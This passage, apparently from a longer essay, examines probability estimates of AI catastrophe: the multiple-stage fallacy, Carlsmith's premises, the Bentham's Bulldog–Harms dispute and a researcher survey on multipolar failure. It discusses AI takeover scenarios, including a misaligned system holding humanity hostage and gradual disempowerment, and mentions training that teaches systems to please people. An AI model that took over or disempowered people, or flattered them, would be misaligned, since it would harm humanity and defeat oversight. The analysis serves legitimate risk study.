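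The analysis supports this with a theorem about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and learn from what they can prove. If a simple process produces a series of statements consistent with the reasoner's theory, the reasoner's probability for the next statement, given all the earlier ones, approaches 100 per cent as the series grows. But the theorem describes the long run, and Carlsmith's list has only six premises.

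One reader replied, perhaps as a joke, with a multi-stage estimate of a forecaster's chance of avoiding the fallacy. The reader assumed chances of 90, 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 per cent of not underestimating six successive probabilities, and multiplied them to get an 8 per cent chance of a correct model. That result is unreliable if multiplying made-up stages is an unreliable method.

#### Correlated reviewers and correlated premises

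A correlation between reviewers' estimates doesn't show that the premises are correlated. Suppose an optimist gives each of two premises a 20 per cent chance and a pessimist gives each 80 per cent. Their estimates are perfectly correlated, but both people may believe that the premises are independent, and they may be right. If every reviewer gave the same figures, their estimates would show no correlation, even if the premises almost always came true together. Carlsmith also asked for conditional probabilities, so each reviewer should already have allowed for any connection between the premises.

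The correlation does matter to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Nine reviewers gave a figure for every premise. Averaging their figures for each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent. The second method is correct for someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right.

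The difference comes from the updating that the LessWrong analysis describes. Each of the nine reviewers starts with an 11 per cent share of the reader's trust. If the first three premises come true, Kokotajlo's share rises to 24 per cent, because he gave them high probabilities, and Thorstad's falls almost to zero. The later premises then look more likely. So uncertainty about whose outlook is right can make the premises correlated in the reader's estimates, even if they are independent in the world.

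The LessWrong analysis gives less weight to missing routes, since most catastrophes of the kind Carlsmith describes would involve all his premises. The one exception it makes is for the alignment premise, because people might lose control through a large network of AI systems that are each aligned. That scenario is close to gradual disempowerment, so including it could substantially change an estimate of multipolar failure even though it makes little difference to Carlsmith's total.

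### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

A later dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 per cent. He listed five things that could prevent this and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

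| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned systems | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| More advanced methods solve alignment | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

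The multiplication is correct. Bentham's Bulldog considers 2.6 per cent alarmingly high and thinks the world should do much more about the danger. He anticipates the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, replying that his probabilities are conditional and that, unlike with Silver's stages, passing the early ones wouldn't make the last ones nearly certain.

Harms (2026), who works on alignment, argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that Bentham's Bulldog still makes all three of the errors Yudkowsky described. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful, but he doesn't think calling a probability conditional is enough to make it conditional.

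Harms's best evidence is the third stage. By then, ordinary training has failed to align the systems, but several of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism are ordinary training methods, such as rewarding good behaviour in many situations. Harms thinks it would be more natural to combine the two alignment stages, which together have a 91 per cent chance of success. A single figure makes the optimism easier to see. A ban may also appear twice, because the first stage includes a possible worldwide ban on building superintelligence and the fourth depends on people shutting it down.

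Harms also objects to Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion of taking an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it by general experience instead of its details. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99 per cent sounds reasonable for a distant year like 2093. Together, these estimates imply a 63 per cent risk over the century, although the person knows nothing in particular about any of those years.

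In discussing middling probabilities, Harms examines Bentham's Bulldog's 60 per cent chance of a shutdown. He says the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, agree to stop it, succeed, and then keep the technology banned. Multiplying an 80 per cent chance for each of these five steps gives 33 per cent. Harms objects to this method when it is used to argue the opposite way. The steps are probably correlated, since a disaster frightening enough to unite governments would be hard to miss and might also sustain a ban. Splitting the shutdown into five steps therefore doesn't show that 60 per cent is too high, though it may be.

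Changing the inputs shows how much these objections matter. If the chance of a shutdown is 33 per cent instead of 60, the risk rises from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent. If the failure of ordinary training also means that advanced methods have only a 30 per cent chance of working, instead of 70, the risk rises to about 10 per cent. These two changes roughly quadruple the estimate, but catastrophe becomes nearly certain only if one rejects the 70 per cent chance that ordinary training works, as Harms does.

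#### The missing routes

Harms lists several ways to reach catastrophe that the five stages leave out. People could use aligned AI to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog gives this danger a separate and higher probability of about 8 per cent. One misaligned system might hold humanity hostage with a terrible weapon even if nearly all the others were aligned. Humanity might also be gradually disempowered or outcompeted, for which Harms recommends reading *What failure looks like*.

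Gradual disempowerment could change the estimate more than anything else on this list. Bentham's Bulldog counts a future as safe from misaligned AI once the systems are aligned, and by his figures about 82 per cent of futures have aligned superintelligent systems. If people gradually lost control in 5 per cent of those futures, that would add 4.1 percentage points, more than his whole estimate for misaligned AI. The 5 per cent is invented, and Bentham's Bulldog might reply that aligned systems would warn people and help them keep control. But refining his five probabilities would not reveal this risk, because his calculation leaves out what happens after the systems are aligned.

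Harms suggests replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of an early disaster, and if they build it, things might still turn out well. He thinks anyone who gives less than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if people build it is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply a risk of 2.9 per cent if people build superintelligence, and 7.2 per cent if they build it and would never shut it down. The second figure is above Harms's threshold, so some of the apparent disagreement is about whether people will stop in time. Both writers want people to be ready to stop. But 7.2 per cent is very far from the book's claim that everyone would die.

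#### Replies in the comments

The most effective reply to Harms concerned the second stage. Bentham's Bulldog had credited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Harms argued that this teaches systems to please people and that newer models rely on it less. A commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using the term loosely for all of today's practical alignment methods, and Harms accepted the correction after checking with him. Harms's criticism of the 70 per cent figure therefore applies mainly to one method, although he still doubts that the others are enough.

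The same commenter thought Harms had changed his standard partway through. Harms first complained that some models behave badly by ordinary human standards, then asked whether Claude had the correct position on difficult questions in moral philosophy. The commenter argued that an AI system, like a person, may need only principles that are good enough for its job. Harms agreed that it needn't be perfect, but wanted a higher standard for AI because systems may get much more power than most people. For the multipolar stories, the right standard depends on how many jobs people hand over, because a flaw that is harmless in one assistant could be dangerous in the systems that run most companies.

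Another commenter argued that if catastrophe requires several conditions, the failure of any one of them is enough for safety, so an argument with many stages should give a low probability. The logic is sound, but it assumes that catastrophe is the outcome with many requirements, which Soares disputes. The same commenter accepted that multi-stage arguments have pitfalls but added that someone is still unlikely to win the lottery and be struck by lightning. That example works because the two events are rare and unrelated, while the stages of an AI catastrophe may be neither.

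A third exchange was about Harms's claim that Bentham's Bulldog is more confident of a good outcome than the average expert. A commenter replied that the median estimate in a survey of thousands of AI experts was 5 per cent, close to Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6, and that expert forecasters gave less than 1 per cent. Harms answered that a factor of two was the difference he meant. Comparing these figures doesn't test whether the five stages are right, since a bad calculation can still produce a typical number.

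### Estimates for multipolar stories

Most personal estimates don't distinguish between one dominant system and many. According to Bentham's Bulldog's review, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is about 10 per cent, Carl Shulman's is 20 per cent and Lifland's is about a third. A commenter on Harms's essay says Christiano gives a 20 per cent chance of human extinction within ten years of powerful AI. This second-hand figure covers only extinction, so it isn't comparable with the expected loss he estimated in the interview with Filan. Harms says Yudkowsky avoids giving a number, but guesses he would put the chance of catastrophe at around 99 per cent if people built strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment. That figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which allows for the possibility that people don't build it.

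In one survey, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several stories of how it happened. Clarke and Martin reported the average answers in 2021.

| Explanation of the catastrophe | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single superintelligence takes over | 16% |
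| *What failure looks like*, Part I | 18% |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | 16% |
| War or misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Christiano's two stories together have a share of 34 per cent, about twice that of the single superintelligence. (The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.) Many of these researchers therefore considered multipolar failure at least as plausible as the older story. The true multipolar share could be higher, since some of the "other" answers described variations on the three named stories, and a story like the Flash War might count as war. But the survey was done before AI agents were in wide use and before Kulveit and colleagues published their account of gradual disempowerment, so the respondents might hold different views today. It also covered only people who had chosen to work on AI risk.

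These shares assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't measure how likely one is. One person who has estimated both the shares and the total risk can validly multiply them. If that person put the total risk at 10 per cent, Christiano's two stories would contribute 3.4 percentage points. Multiplying a group's average estimates, however, can give a badly wrong result.

Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 50 per cent and gives multipolar stories a 10 per cent share of it, while another puts the total at 2 per cent and gives them a 58 per cent share. The average share is 34 per cent, as in the survey, and the average total risk is 26 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives 8.8 per cent, but the researchers' own estimates for multipolar failure are 5 per cent and about 1.2 per cent, which average 3.1 per cent.

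Even a correct answer would give only the probability of Christiano's stories, which need just one of the four premises. To estimate the probability of all four, a survey would have to ask the same people directly how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true.
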